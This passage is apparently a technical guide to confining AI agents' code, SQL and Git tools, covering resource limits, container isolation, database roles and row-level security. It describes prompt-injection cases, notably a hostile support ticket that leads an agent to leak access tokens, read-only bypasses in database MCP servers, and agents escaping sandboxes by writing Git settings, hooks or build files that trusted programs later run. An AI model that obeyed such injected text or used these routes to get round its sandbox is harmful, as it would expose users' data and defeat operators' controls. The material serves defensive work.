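#include <iostream>

int main() {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= 100; i++) total += i;
    std::cout << total << "\n";
}
```

The harness has this text in a variable called `source`. It sets the limits and passes the program to llm-sandbox:

```python
limits = {
    "network_mode": "none",
    "mem_limit": "512m",
    "pids_limit": 64,
    "user": "1000:1000",
}

with SandboxSession(lang="cpp", workdir="/tmp/sandbox",
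                    runtime_configs=limits) as session:
    result = session.run(source, timeout=20)
```

The program has no network access and is limited to 512 MB of memory, 64 processes and 20 seconds. It runs under an ordinary account instead of root, so that account needs write access to the working folder.

llm-sandbox creates the container and copies the source into it. The handler then needs two commands, which in simplified form look like this:

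```bash
g++ -std=c++17 main.cpp -o test
./test
```

ByteDance's *C++* gives nearly the same compile command for the company's sandbox, with a few libraries added. The compiler starts several helper programs, which count towards the memory and process limits. If the source contains an error, compilation stops and the model receives the error message. Otherwise, `./test` prints 5050. llm-sandbox returns this output with exit code 0 (success) and removes the container.

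The limits matter when the program goes wrong:

| Mistake | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A loop never ends | 20 seconds | llm-sandbox kills the container |
| A list keeps growing | 512 MB | The kernel kills the program |
| A program keeps starting copies of itself | 64 processes | The kernel refuses to start more |

If the host has swap space, which is disk space used as extra memory, the operator should limit that too. These settings don't limit how much the program prints or writes to disk. Anthropic's container limits `/tmp` to 100 MB, and the harness can cut off very long output before sending it to the model.

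A time limit can apply to elapsed time or to the time the processor spends working. Rustbox, a small sandbox service, gives C++ programs in coding tests 10 seconds of elapsed time, including compilation, and 8 seconds of processor time, according to its *Supported Languages* documentation. A limit on processor time alone would let a program that only waits occupy a container indefinitely.

### Java: more threads, and no Security Manager

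Java programs run in the Java virtual machine (JVM), a language runtime that doesn't isolate programs the way a Firecracker virtual machine does. The JVM starts many threads before the user's program begins. Linux counts threads towards the process limit, so a limit that suits C++ can be too low for the JVM to start.

Rustbox's settings for coding tests give languages different limits. C++ gets 256 MB of memory and 8 processes, while Java gets 512 MB and 1,024 processes. Go, whose runtime uses several threads like Java's, also gets 1,024 processes. In the settings for AI agents, every language gets 2 GB and 256 processes. One set of limits is simpler to maintain, but the machine must be able to handle many containers reaching them at once.

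Java keeps its objects in an area of memory called the heap, but threads and compiled code use memory outside it. If the operator lets the heap grow to the container's full memory limit, the kernel may kill the JVM before Java can report that it has run out of memory.

Older versions of Java have an in-process sandbox, the Security Manager, which can stop a program from opening a file or contacting a host. Java's developers marked it for removal in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24. llm-sandbox's default image uses Java 11, which still has the Security Manager, but a service that relied on it would lose that protection when it upgraded to Java 24 or later. The container therefore has to enforce the file and network limits.

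### R and Ruby: the shell and native code

An agent with an R or Ruby tool can run shell commands through built-in functions, just as the "Python-only" agent could start any installed program. Withholding a Bash tool doesn't prevent this unless the image has no shell or the sandbox stops programs from starting one.

Many R and Ruby packages also contain native extensions, parts written in a compiled language such as C, which can bypass restrictions on R or Ruby functions. Installing a package from source may require a compiler, so it is better to build an image with the approved packages in advance. The final image can then omit the compiler, and programs can run without a network connection.

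llm-sandbox collects charts as PNG, SVG, PDF or HTML files. SVG and HTML files can contain JavaScript, which leaves the sandbox with the chart. Displaying these files in the application's own web page carries the same risk as running NVIDIA's charts there. The application can instead convert the chart to PNG inside the sandbox or show it in an isolated frame.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

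The limits so far depend on the kernel enforcing them correctly. Every language can reach the kernel, so the choice of isolation depends more on who supplies the code and what else runs on the machine than on the language. Anthropic compares an ordinary container with gVisor and with Firecracker, which runs microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly:

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
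|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the program's system calls | The host's kernel | gVisor, which handles most of them itself | The microVM's own kernel |
| What a flaw there could expose | The host and its other containers | gVisor's own process, with limited access to the host's kernel | That microVM |
| What an attacker still needs to reach the host | Nothing more | A flaw in the host's kernel that gVisor leaves within reach | A flaw in Firecracker or the host's virtualisation software |
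| Cost | Low | Almost none for pure calculation, but some file work is 10 to 200 times slower | Starts in under 125 milliseconds, with under 5 MiB of extra memory |

Firecracker's memory figure doesn't include what the microVM's own kernel and programs use. The operator has to maintain that kernel and find a way to pass files and network requests in and out. Anthropic warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the virtual machine's security depends on the software that runs it and emulates its hardware.

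How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. A C++ program that spends a minute on arithmetic should run at nearly full speed, but compiling it may be noticeably slower because the compiler opens many small files. Installing npm packages has the same problem. Pigment's agent mostly does calculations on data already in the container, which suits gVisor well.

An ordinary container with strict limits is reasonable for a company's own staff working on data they can already see. A kernel flaw could do more harm in a service that runs code for many customers on one machine, so gVisor or a microVM is worth the overhead there. gVisor works underneath Docker or Kubernetes, so llm-sandbox's handlers can stay the same. Huynh does not list Firecracker as a backend, so a developer would have to add it or use container software that starts each container in a microVM.

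## SQL: giving an agent a database connection

SQL is a language for querying and changing databases. An agent with a SQL tool can answer many questions, such as which customers have waited longest for a reply, without a developer writing a function for each one. The model writes a small program, as it does in Python or Bash, but a database server runs it, usually on another machine.

A sandbox around the agent therefore gives little help. Ana's agent might send either of these statements to her company's PostgreSQL database:

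```sql
SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE id = 41;
DELETE FROM tickets;
```

The first statement reads one support ticket and the second deletes all of them. Both leave the sandbox as a few bytes on a permitted connection, and the database server carries out the deletion. Whether the deletion succeeds depends on the database account the agent logged in with, which PostgreSQL calls a role.

### What a query can do

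| Ability | PostgreSQL feature | What the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change data | `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` | Permission on the table |
| Change permissions | `GRANT` | Ownership, or the right to pass a permission on |
| Run stored code | Functions and procedures | Permission to execute, which every role has by default |
| Read the server's files | `COPY` and some functions | `pg_read_server_files` or superuser |
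| Write the server's files | `COPY` and some functions | `pg_write_server_files` or superuser |
| Start programs on the server | `COPY` with a program | `pg_execute_server_program` or superuser |

`COPY` moves data between a table and a file or program. According to PostgreSQL's *COPY(7)*, the server opens the file or runs the program itself, so limits on Ana's laptop don't apply. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* warns that the three privileges for accessing files and running programs bypass the database's own permission checks and could be used to gain superuser access.

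An agent shouldn't log in as a superuser, because a superuser is exempt from nearly all permission checks. In late 2025, PostgreSQL's developers discussed letting operators disable the program feature even for superusers. Heikki Linnakangas objected that a superuser has many other ways to reach the shell. Tom Lane, on the pgsql-hackers mailing list, called restricting superusers "pretty hopeless". Another participant replied that attackers benefited most from the feature.

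Checking that a query starts with `SELECT` doesn't make it safe, because a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. Akamai found an MCP server for the Apache Pinot database that made only this check, so a caller could read any table. Postgres MCP Pro had a stricter check that compared function names with a list, but it didn't cover functions in the `FROM` clause. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that callers could use this gap to read the server's files.

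### SQLite and DuckDB

SQLite and DuckDB are libraries that run inside the application's process instead of on a separate server. They have no roles to restrict, but a kernel sandbox around the process does limit the files and connections a query can reach. Both also have settings of their own:

| Risk | SQLite | DuckDB |
|---|---|---|
| Opening other files | Set the limit on attached databases to 0 | Set `enable_external_access` to `false` |
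| Loading native code | Keep extension loading off | Turn off automatic loading and community extensions |
| Using too much time or memory | Progress handler and heap limit | `memory_limit`, with a timeout in the application |
| Undoing the settings | Refuse configuration commands with the authorizer | Set `lock_configuration` to `true` |

SQLite's `ATTACH` command opens a second database file. SQLite extensions are native libraries that run with the application's full authority, and the documentation for Xqlite, a SQLite library for the Elixir language, says never to enable them on a connection that runs untrusted SQL.

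SQLite's *Defense Against The Dark Arts* also recommends an authorizer, a function in the application that SQLite calls to check whether each action in a statement is allowed. Leifer's *SQLite Database Authorization and Access Control with Python* lists reading a particular column as one such action, so an application can let an agent read ticket texts but not customers' email addresses.

DuckDB is built for analysing data wherever it happens to be, so by default a query can read any file the process can, contact the network and load extensions. It can also use any cloud login stored in DuckDB's secrets manager, for example to write to a company's storage. If the agent needs only a folder of reports, the application can run these lines before accepting a query:

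```sql
SET allowed_directories = ['/data/reports'];
SET enable_external_access = false;
SET allow_community_extensions = false;
SET memory_limit = '2GB';
SET lock_configuration = true;
```

The lock comes last because it blocks all later changes, including the application's own. Willison (2026) tested similar settings in *DuckDB Security Constraints for Untrusted Query Execution* and found that they confined queries to approved sources. But DuckDB describes them as an extra layer of protection, and tells developers to treat SQL like Bash or Python code and run untrusted queries in a proper sandbox.

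### The read-only transaction in the reference PostgreSQL server

In November 2024, Anthropic released a PostgreSQL MCP server as an example for other developers. It included a tool that ran any query the model wrote but was supposed to allow only reads. The server opened a read-only transaction (a group of statements that the database treats as one unit), ran the query, and then rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL blocks ordinary changes to data inside a read-only transaction.

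Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why this didn't hold. The database driver accepted several statements in one string, so one statement could end the transaction and PostgreSQL would run the rest with all the privileges of the server's role. Someone who could get a statement into the model's query, for instance by asking a chatbot to run it, could delete every table.

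The repaired server sends the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one SQL statement. It also closes the connection after each call instead of returning it to a shared pool.

Few users received this fix from Anthropic. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the release, and Datadog reported it again in April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries fixed its own version within a day of receiving the patch. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but never published a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

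A restricted role would have protected the tables. The read-only mode applied only to the transaction, which the query could end. A role's privileges are stored in the database, and PostgreSQL checks them for each statement, inside or outside a transaction. If the role has no permission to delete tickets and no way to give itself that permission, an attacker who ends the transaction still can't delete them.

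Datadog Security Labs calls the role a partial mitigation because any role can change some of its own session settings. If users share a connection pool, one user's query could set the time limit to one millisecond, and the next user's queries would fail until the server replaced the connection. Closing the connection after each call prevents this.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-12045* describes the same flaw in the AI assistant of pgAdmin 4, a program for managing PostgreSQL, where the hostile instructions could come from the database's own contents. Sawicki reported that a read-only tool for MySQL, another database system, also accepted several statements at once. Vivek's *MCP Servers for SQL* (2026) reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers, including MariaDB's official one.

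Amazon's PostgreSQL MCP server used a list of forbidden SQL instead, and in September 2026 the company announced two flaws in it. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) says the list was incomplete, so a query could change data in read-only mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) says the second flaw let a query start programs on the database's host, but only if the operator had connected the server as a superuser or with the privilege to run programs. Operators who had followed the company's advice to use a minimal role would have been protected from the second flaw even before it was known.

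### Supabase and the support ticket

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, and its MCP server lets coding agents work on them. In 2025 the security company General Analysis described an attack that works even when SQL is handled correctly. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker posing as a customer, contains instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can open.

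The agent was using `service_role`, an account that bypasses row-level security, PostgreSQL's rules about which rows each role may see. That account had permission to run every statement the agent issued. The connection alone also supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because the agent could write its answer where the attacker would see it.

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News that the company had already begun wrapping query results in a warning telling the model not to follow instructions in them. The published attacks then stopped working, even on a weaker model. The engineer still called prompt injection generally unsolved, and complained that General Analysis hadn't followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

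Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that the company's server did not bypass row-level security. The second claim is technically correct, because PostgreSQL applied its rules as designed, but those rules exempted the agent's account and so gave no protection in this scenario. Supabase conceded that its warnings and classifier experiments had reduced the risk without removing it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data.

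The server now has three optional limits, according to Supabase's documentation. Read-only mode runs queries as a read-only PostgreSQL user and disables the tools that make changes. Project scoping restricts the agent to one project instead of every project in the organisation. Feature groups let the developer leave out sets of tools. Supabase recommends the first two by default, but a developer who connects using only the server's address gets neither.

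Read-only mode blocks the route in General Analysis's scenario because the agent can no longer add a message to the ticket. A separate database with invented customers is safer still, since a successful attacker would find nothing worth stealing, but it doesn't help a company whose agent has to answer questions about real customers.

### A small database with limits

Suppose Ana answers support tickets, and the company's database also contains keys for outside services. An administrator could set up access for her agent like this:

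```sql
CREATE TABLE tickets (id int PRIMARY KEY, reader text,
                      body text, status text);
CREATE TABLE api_keys (service text, secret text);

CREATE ROLE ana_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO ana_agent;

ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets
  FOR SELECT USING (reader = current_user);
```

The agent has its own role, separate from Ana's, so it can have fewer rights than she does. It can read `tickets` but not `api_keys`, because the administrator hasn't given it permission to read that table. PostgreSQL can also limit the permission to certain columns.

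PostgreSQL checks the policy against each row, so when `ana_agent` asks for all tickets, it gets only those with `ana_agent` in the `reader` column, whatever conditions the model put in its query. If the administrator turns on row-level security but forgets to add a policy, the agent sees no rows. But according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and normally the table's owner are exempt, so the agent's role must not be any of these.

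Developers of an application with thousands of customers may not want to create a role for each one. They can instead use one shared role and put the customer's identity in a session variable, which the policy checks. Vivek recommends taking the identity from the customer's login, never from the model, and setting it with `SET LOCAL` so that it expires at the end of the transaction and doesn't carry over to the next customer's query. This approach works well when developers write the SQL, but a query written by the model may be able to change the variable, so a separate role or a set of fixed queries is safer.

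The harness should send each query as a single prepared statement, in a read-only transaction on a new connection. A single statement can still change data, because PostgreSQL allows an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` inside a longer query. The read-only transaction blocks these changes, and the role's lack of write permissions would stop them even if the transaction didn't.

Time and row limits keep a mistaken query from slowing the database for everyone else. The harness can set PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` to five seconds on each connection, and can itself cancel any query that runs longer. It can also stop reading after 200 rows. It should limit the size of the result as well, because a query can combine thousands of tickets into one row. These limits don't keep data secret, since the agent can run another query to get the next 200 rows.

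Ana also wants the agent to close tickets. Permission to update the table would let it rewrite customers' messages, so the administrator creates a procedure for this one change:

```sql
CREATE PROCEDURE close_ticket(ticket int)
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
  UPDATE public.tickets SET status = 'closed'
  WHERE id = ticket AND reader = session_user;
$$;

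REVOKE ALL ON PROCEDURE close_ticket FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE close_ticket TO ana_agent;
```

`SECURITY DEFINER` makes the procedure run with its owner's rights, so the agent can close a ticket without permission to update the table. The owner is normally exempt from the row policy, so the procedure has to repeat the rule. It uses `session_user`, the role that logged in, because `current_user` is the owner while the procedure runs. The `search_path` line fixes where PostgreSQL looks up names, so a caller can't substitute its own object.

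The `REVOKE` line is easy to forget. PostgreSQL lets every role execute new functions and procedures by default, so a role that can only read tables may still be able to change them through an old procedure written for another purpose. An administrator should list what the agent's role can execute as well as which tables it can read.

The harness gives the model `close_ticket` as a separate tool that takes only a ticket number, so the harness can ask Ana before each closure without interrupting her about every query. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server goes further by giving the model defined entities with permissions for each role instead of the database's raw structure.

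### When the agent reads a hostile ticket

Even with these limits, ticket 41 can contain instructions that hijack the agent. Ana's agent needs to read tickets to do its job, and if hijacked, it can read every ticket it has access to, including any in which customers have pasted passwords or addresses. The row policy keeps the attacker away from Ben's tickets, and the role's lack of permission on `api_keys` protects the company's keys, but neither protects Ana's other customers.

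The attacker still needs a way to get the data out. `close_ticket` can't carry it, because it accepts a number and always writes the same word. A second procedure for replying to customers would accept any text, so the attacker could use it to send data out the way General Analysis described. An email tool or a web browser in the same session would also let the attacker send data out, even if the database connection is read-only.

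If the agent must send replies, Ana can approve each one. Supabase recommends manual approval but warns that part of a request may be off-screen. The approval prompt should show the whole reply and its recipient, because the reply's text may have come from a query that looked harmless.

A commenter on Hacker News proposed splitting the work between two models instead, one that reads the tickets but has no database tool, and another that writes the SQL but never sees a customer's text. Ordinary code between them passes on only values it can check, such as a ticket number or one of five categories. An attacker could still get a ticket put in the wrong category, but couldn't tell the second model what to query. The commenter thought connecting Cursor to a production database was "insane". Cursor kept everything in one conversation, so it couldn't separate the work this way.

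This design suits sorting and counting tickets. It is much harder to use when the answer depends on what customers wrote, because a model eventually has to read the text and the private records together. That model should have no tool that sends anything out. Its answer may still be wrong, since a ticket can contain an instruction to describe an angry customer as satisfied, so Ana should check the original ticket before acting on anything important.

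## A Git tool and a file-writing tool used together

Adding an email tool would make Ana's database connection more dangerous, and a review of either tool alone would miss this. A Git tool and a file-writing tool are a less obvious pair. Together they can let an agent run any program on the machine, although neither is meant to run programs.

### How writing a file can start a program

Git keeps a project's history and settings in a repository, usually a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project. It also reads system-wide and per-user settings files, but the repository's own settings normally override them. A developer can therefore use a company email address for commits at work and a private one for commits to a hobby project.

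Some settings contain the name of a program or a line of shell code, which Git runs at certain moments:

| Kind of setting | When Git runs the program |
|---|---|
| Editor | When the user writes a commit message |
| Credential helper | When Git logs in to another server |
| File monitor | Before Git looks for changed files |
| Filter | When Git prepares a file for a commit or restores one from the history |
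| Hook | At a chosen event, such as just before a commit |

Hooks used to be script files in a folder of their own. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) explains that since April 2026, developers can also define them in a settings file:

```ini
[hook "spelling"]
    event = commit-msg
    command = ~/bin/spellcheck
```

These lines make Git run Ana's spelling checker on every commit message. They apply to all her projects if they are in her personal settings, or just to one project if they are in its `.git/config`. An agent that can write to `.git/config` can therefore choose programs for Git to run, even if the operator has protected the hooks folder.

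According to Git's manual, it is generally safe to clone (download a copy of) a stranger's repository, because cloning doesn't copy settings or hooks. It isn't safe to run Git in a project that arrived with its `.git` folder inside, for example in a zip file. By default, Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user. But an agent on a laptop usually runs under the user's account, so the files it writes belong to the user and this check rarely stops it.

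Git's developers have discussed stricter rules for years. In *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, Stolee (2022) proposed that Git run only programs that are named in the user's or system's settings or are on a list of known tools. But most settings that name programs are useful because they can differ between projects, and Stolee acknowledged that Git's commitment to compatibility might rule out the change. Git 2.54 still accepts hooks from a repository's own settings.

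### Three flaws in the reference Git server

Anthropic's reference Git server, `mcp-server-git`, lets an agent compare versions, make commits and switch branches through MCP. In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in it that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection.

CVE-2025-68143 concerned `git_init`, a tool that created new repositories. NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* explains that the tool accepted any folder the server could reach, so the server's other Git tools could then work on that folder. The developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because the server was only supposed to work on existing repositories.

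The second flaw was that the server never checked the model's requests against the `--repository` option, which an operator could set at startup to confine the server to one project. According to *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the server now resolves both the requested path and the permitted repository's path, following any symbolic links, and refuses requests outside that repository.

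CVE-2025-68144 was an argument injection vulnerability. Two tools passed the model's text straight to Git, which could read it as an option and overwrite a file. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now rejects text that begins with a hyphen and checks that any other text refers to a real version in the repository.

Version 2025.12.18 contains all three fixes, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists another flaw that was not fixed until version 2026.1.14. The flaw was in the tool that adds files to the next commit. The server checked which repository the model had named, but not whether each file was inside it.

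### Why the filesystem server made the flaws more serious

None of the three flaws was enough on its own to run a program. According to the timeline in Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, Cyata told Anthropic on 24 June 2025 that the server could open repositories outside its limit and expose private files to the model. The next day, Anthropic marked the report as informative, which meant it did not accept the issue as a vulnerability.

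Cyata sent a second report on 6 July that added the argument injection and a way to run code when the agent also had Anthropic's filesystem server, which reads and writes files. An attacker could use `git_init` and the filesystem server to create a repository, control its settings and have Git run a program. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it in September. The timeline doesn't show which of the two new findings changed Anthropic's mind, but combining the servers clearly made the worst outcome more serious, because an attacker could then run any program with the user's access.

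Public severity scores can fail to reflect the combined risk. NVD's entry for `git_init` gives a score of 6.5 (medium) and doesn't mention file-writing tools. The Hacker News (2026) lists the argument injection at 8.1 on an older scale and 6.4 on a newer one. An operator who looked up each server separately could easily conclude that both were acceptable.

Agents also commonly had both tools. Cyata points out that code editors with a built-in agent usually let it write files, either through the filesystem server or through their own function. The README for Model Context Protocol's reference servers lists the filesystem and Git servers together in a sample configuration, along with the old PostgreSQL server, but warns developers that these servers are meant as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions".

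The 2025 fixes removed one tool and added input checks to others. They didn't change how Git treats the settings of an existing repository, and most coding projects already have a repository. A later version of the server addresses this by blocking any program named in a repository's settings or hooks.

### Files that other programs obey

Git isn't the only program that takes orders from files in a project or a home folder:

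| File | What acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Editor task | The code editor | When someone starts the task or, with some settings, opens the folder |
| Build file, such as `Makefile` or `package.json` | `make` or npm | At the next build or test |
| Git setting or hook | Git | At the next commit, or even the next check for changed files |
| Shell start-up file, such as `.bashrc` | Bash | When the user opens a terminal |
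| The agent's own configuration | The agent | In the next session, perhaps with new hooks or MCP servers |

A sandbox around the agent doesn't cover the user's editor or terminal, which run with the user's normal access. If the agent can write a file that either program runs or loads as configuration, it can affect what happens outside the sandbox without escaping it.

Users have some chance of noticing a dangerous build file. Stolee considers Git not responsible for attacks that rely on someone downloading a project and running `make`, because the user could have read the file first. That check is hard to do when an agent has just changed forty files. Other programs start without the user deciding to run them. Schindelin (2026), in *safe.bareRepository*, points out that many terminals run `git status` in the background to display the current branch, so entering a folder can start a program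 named in its Git settings.

The security company Pillar found this weakness in several products. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could get around their sandboxes, in most cases by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later acted on. It lists the flaws in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI as fixed. Google downgraded both Antigravity reports because it considered the attacks difficult to carry out.

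### Defences and their costs

An operator can make the files in the table read-only. Codex does this with `.git`, which prevents commits from inside the sandbox. Extending the rule to build files would block much of the work people want from a coding agent. Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026) points out that such an agent has to change its project to be useful. Read-only rules suit Git settings, shell start-up files and the agent's configuration better, because ordinary coding tasks rarely need to change them.

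A list of protected paths can also miss the settings of a bare repository. Such a repository has no project folder around it, so its settings sit in what looks like an ordinary folder, and a cloned project can contain one. Schindelin's patch, written for Git 3.0, makes Git ignore a bare repository unless the user names it explicitly. Users of earlier versions can get the same protection by setting `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit` in their personal settings. People who work with bare repositories would then have to name them in their commands.

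Another defence is to give the agent a disposable copy of the project:

```bash
git clone --no-local project agent-copy
```

This creates a copy without the original's settings and hooks. Ana moves it into a container, where the agent can change anything, including `.git`. When the work is done, she takes out a patch (a text file listing the changes) and deletes the rest. She should create the patch inside the container, because fetching directly from the agent's repository would make Git on her laptop process a repository she doesn't trust. A container with access to her original project folder doesn't give this protection, because the agent's changes take effect there immediately.

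A clone leaves out uncommitted work and files that Git doesn't track, such as installed packages and local test data. The agent has to recreate any of these it needs, and Ana can't follow its edits in her usual editor. King (2017), in *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, called working from a clean clone the safest way to look at an untrusted repository, but added that nobody really does it. An agent's harness could make the clone automatically.

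Even a patch from a disposable copy can contain a harmful build file or editor task, so Ana should read it before applying it. If the agent works in her real folder, she may review its changes too late, because her editor can react to a new file as soon as it appears. `git diff` also doesn't show changes inside `.git`, and running it may start a program named in `.git`.

Review takes the user's attention. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes something that starts programs on the host. If the harness asked about every edit to `package.json`, it would interrupt Ana each time the agent added a package. It could instead ask only when the agent changes the commands in that file.

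Finally, a tool can ignore the configuration that comes with a project. The current reference Git server does this, according to a copy of its documentation on the *git* page of Vibe Index, a directory of agent tools. The server overrides the settings that would start a repository's own programs, and it runs no hooks. If the installed version of Git is too old for these overrides, every call fails, which is safer than running without them.

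Developers lose some functions as a result. A hook that looks for passwords in new code doesn't run when the agent commits, so a company that relies on one needs to run the check elsewhere, such as on the server that receives the code. The agent's commits are unsigned. If a project defines its own filter to convert certain files, the agent commits those files unconverted. Filters from the user's personal settings still work, including the one for Git LFS, a common extension for storing large files.

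The overrides apply only to Git commands that the server runs. If a hijacked agent has changed `.git/config` with another tool, Ana's own Git will use the new settings the next time she runs `git commit`. The file-writing tool still needs a rule against changing that file.

The disposable copy is best when an agent reads material from strangers, because it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous files while the agent is working. For short edits that Ana watches, its inconvenience is harder to justify, and read-only rules combined with a Git server that ignores project settings are reasonable.

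### Checking tools in pairs

Suppose Ana's agent has four of the reference servers. The filesystem server can read and write her notes and her project, including `.git`. The Git server is an old version that obeys a repository's settings. The fetch server retrieves any web address, and the time server converts between time zones. The grid lists what each pair can do that neither server can do alone:

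| | Git | Fetch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filesystem** | Run programs | Send private files out | Nothing new |
| **Git** | | Send out the project's history, including passwords deleted long ago | Nothing new |
| **Fetch** | | | Nothing new |

Three of the six pairs create a new capability. Ana can remove the first by upgrading the Git server or by stopping the filesystem server from writing to `.git`. The other two involve web addresses that carry private data. Both would be greatly limited by a rule like ChatGPT's, which accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

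The grid should also include programs that aren't the agent's tools. Ana's editor, terminal and own copy of Git all follow instructions in files that the filesystem server can write. If she left these programs out, her setup would look safer than it is after the Git server upgrade.

Reviewing tools in pairs is manageable for a small set. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. But the 223 tools that Willison counted in ChatGPT Work make 24,753 pairs, which nobody will check by hand. Reviewing pairs also misses dangers that require three tools, such as the lethal trifecta when a separate tool supplies each part, and 223 tools make about 1.8 million groups of three.

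In a larger system, the operator needs to review tools by ability instead. For each tool, the operator records whether it reads private data, reads untrusted text, writes files, contacts the outside or starts programs, and which files control its behavior. Many of the 223 tools will have the same entries. The operator can then check whether any tool writes a file that controls another program, and whether one session has all three parts of the trifecta. A new tool needs another review only if it adds an ability or can access a new location.

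The method depends on accurate records, and the Git server would have been easy to record wrongly. Its tools were described as ways to view and change repositories, so only someone who knew about Git's settings would have recorded that it could start programs. Software updates can also make a record outdated, as Git 2.54 did by adding a new place to define hooks.

Operators should therefore expect to miss some combinations and limit the damage in advance. If the Git server runs in the same container as the file-writing tool, any program that Git starts can use only the files and connections in that container. The shell sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code don't cover MCP servers, so the operator must set up this container separately.
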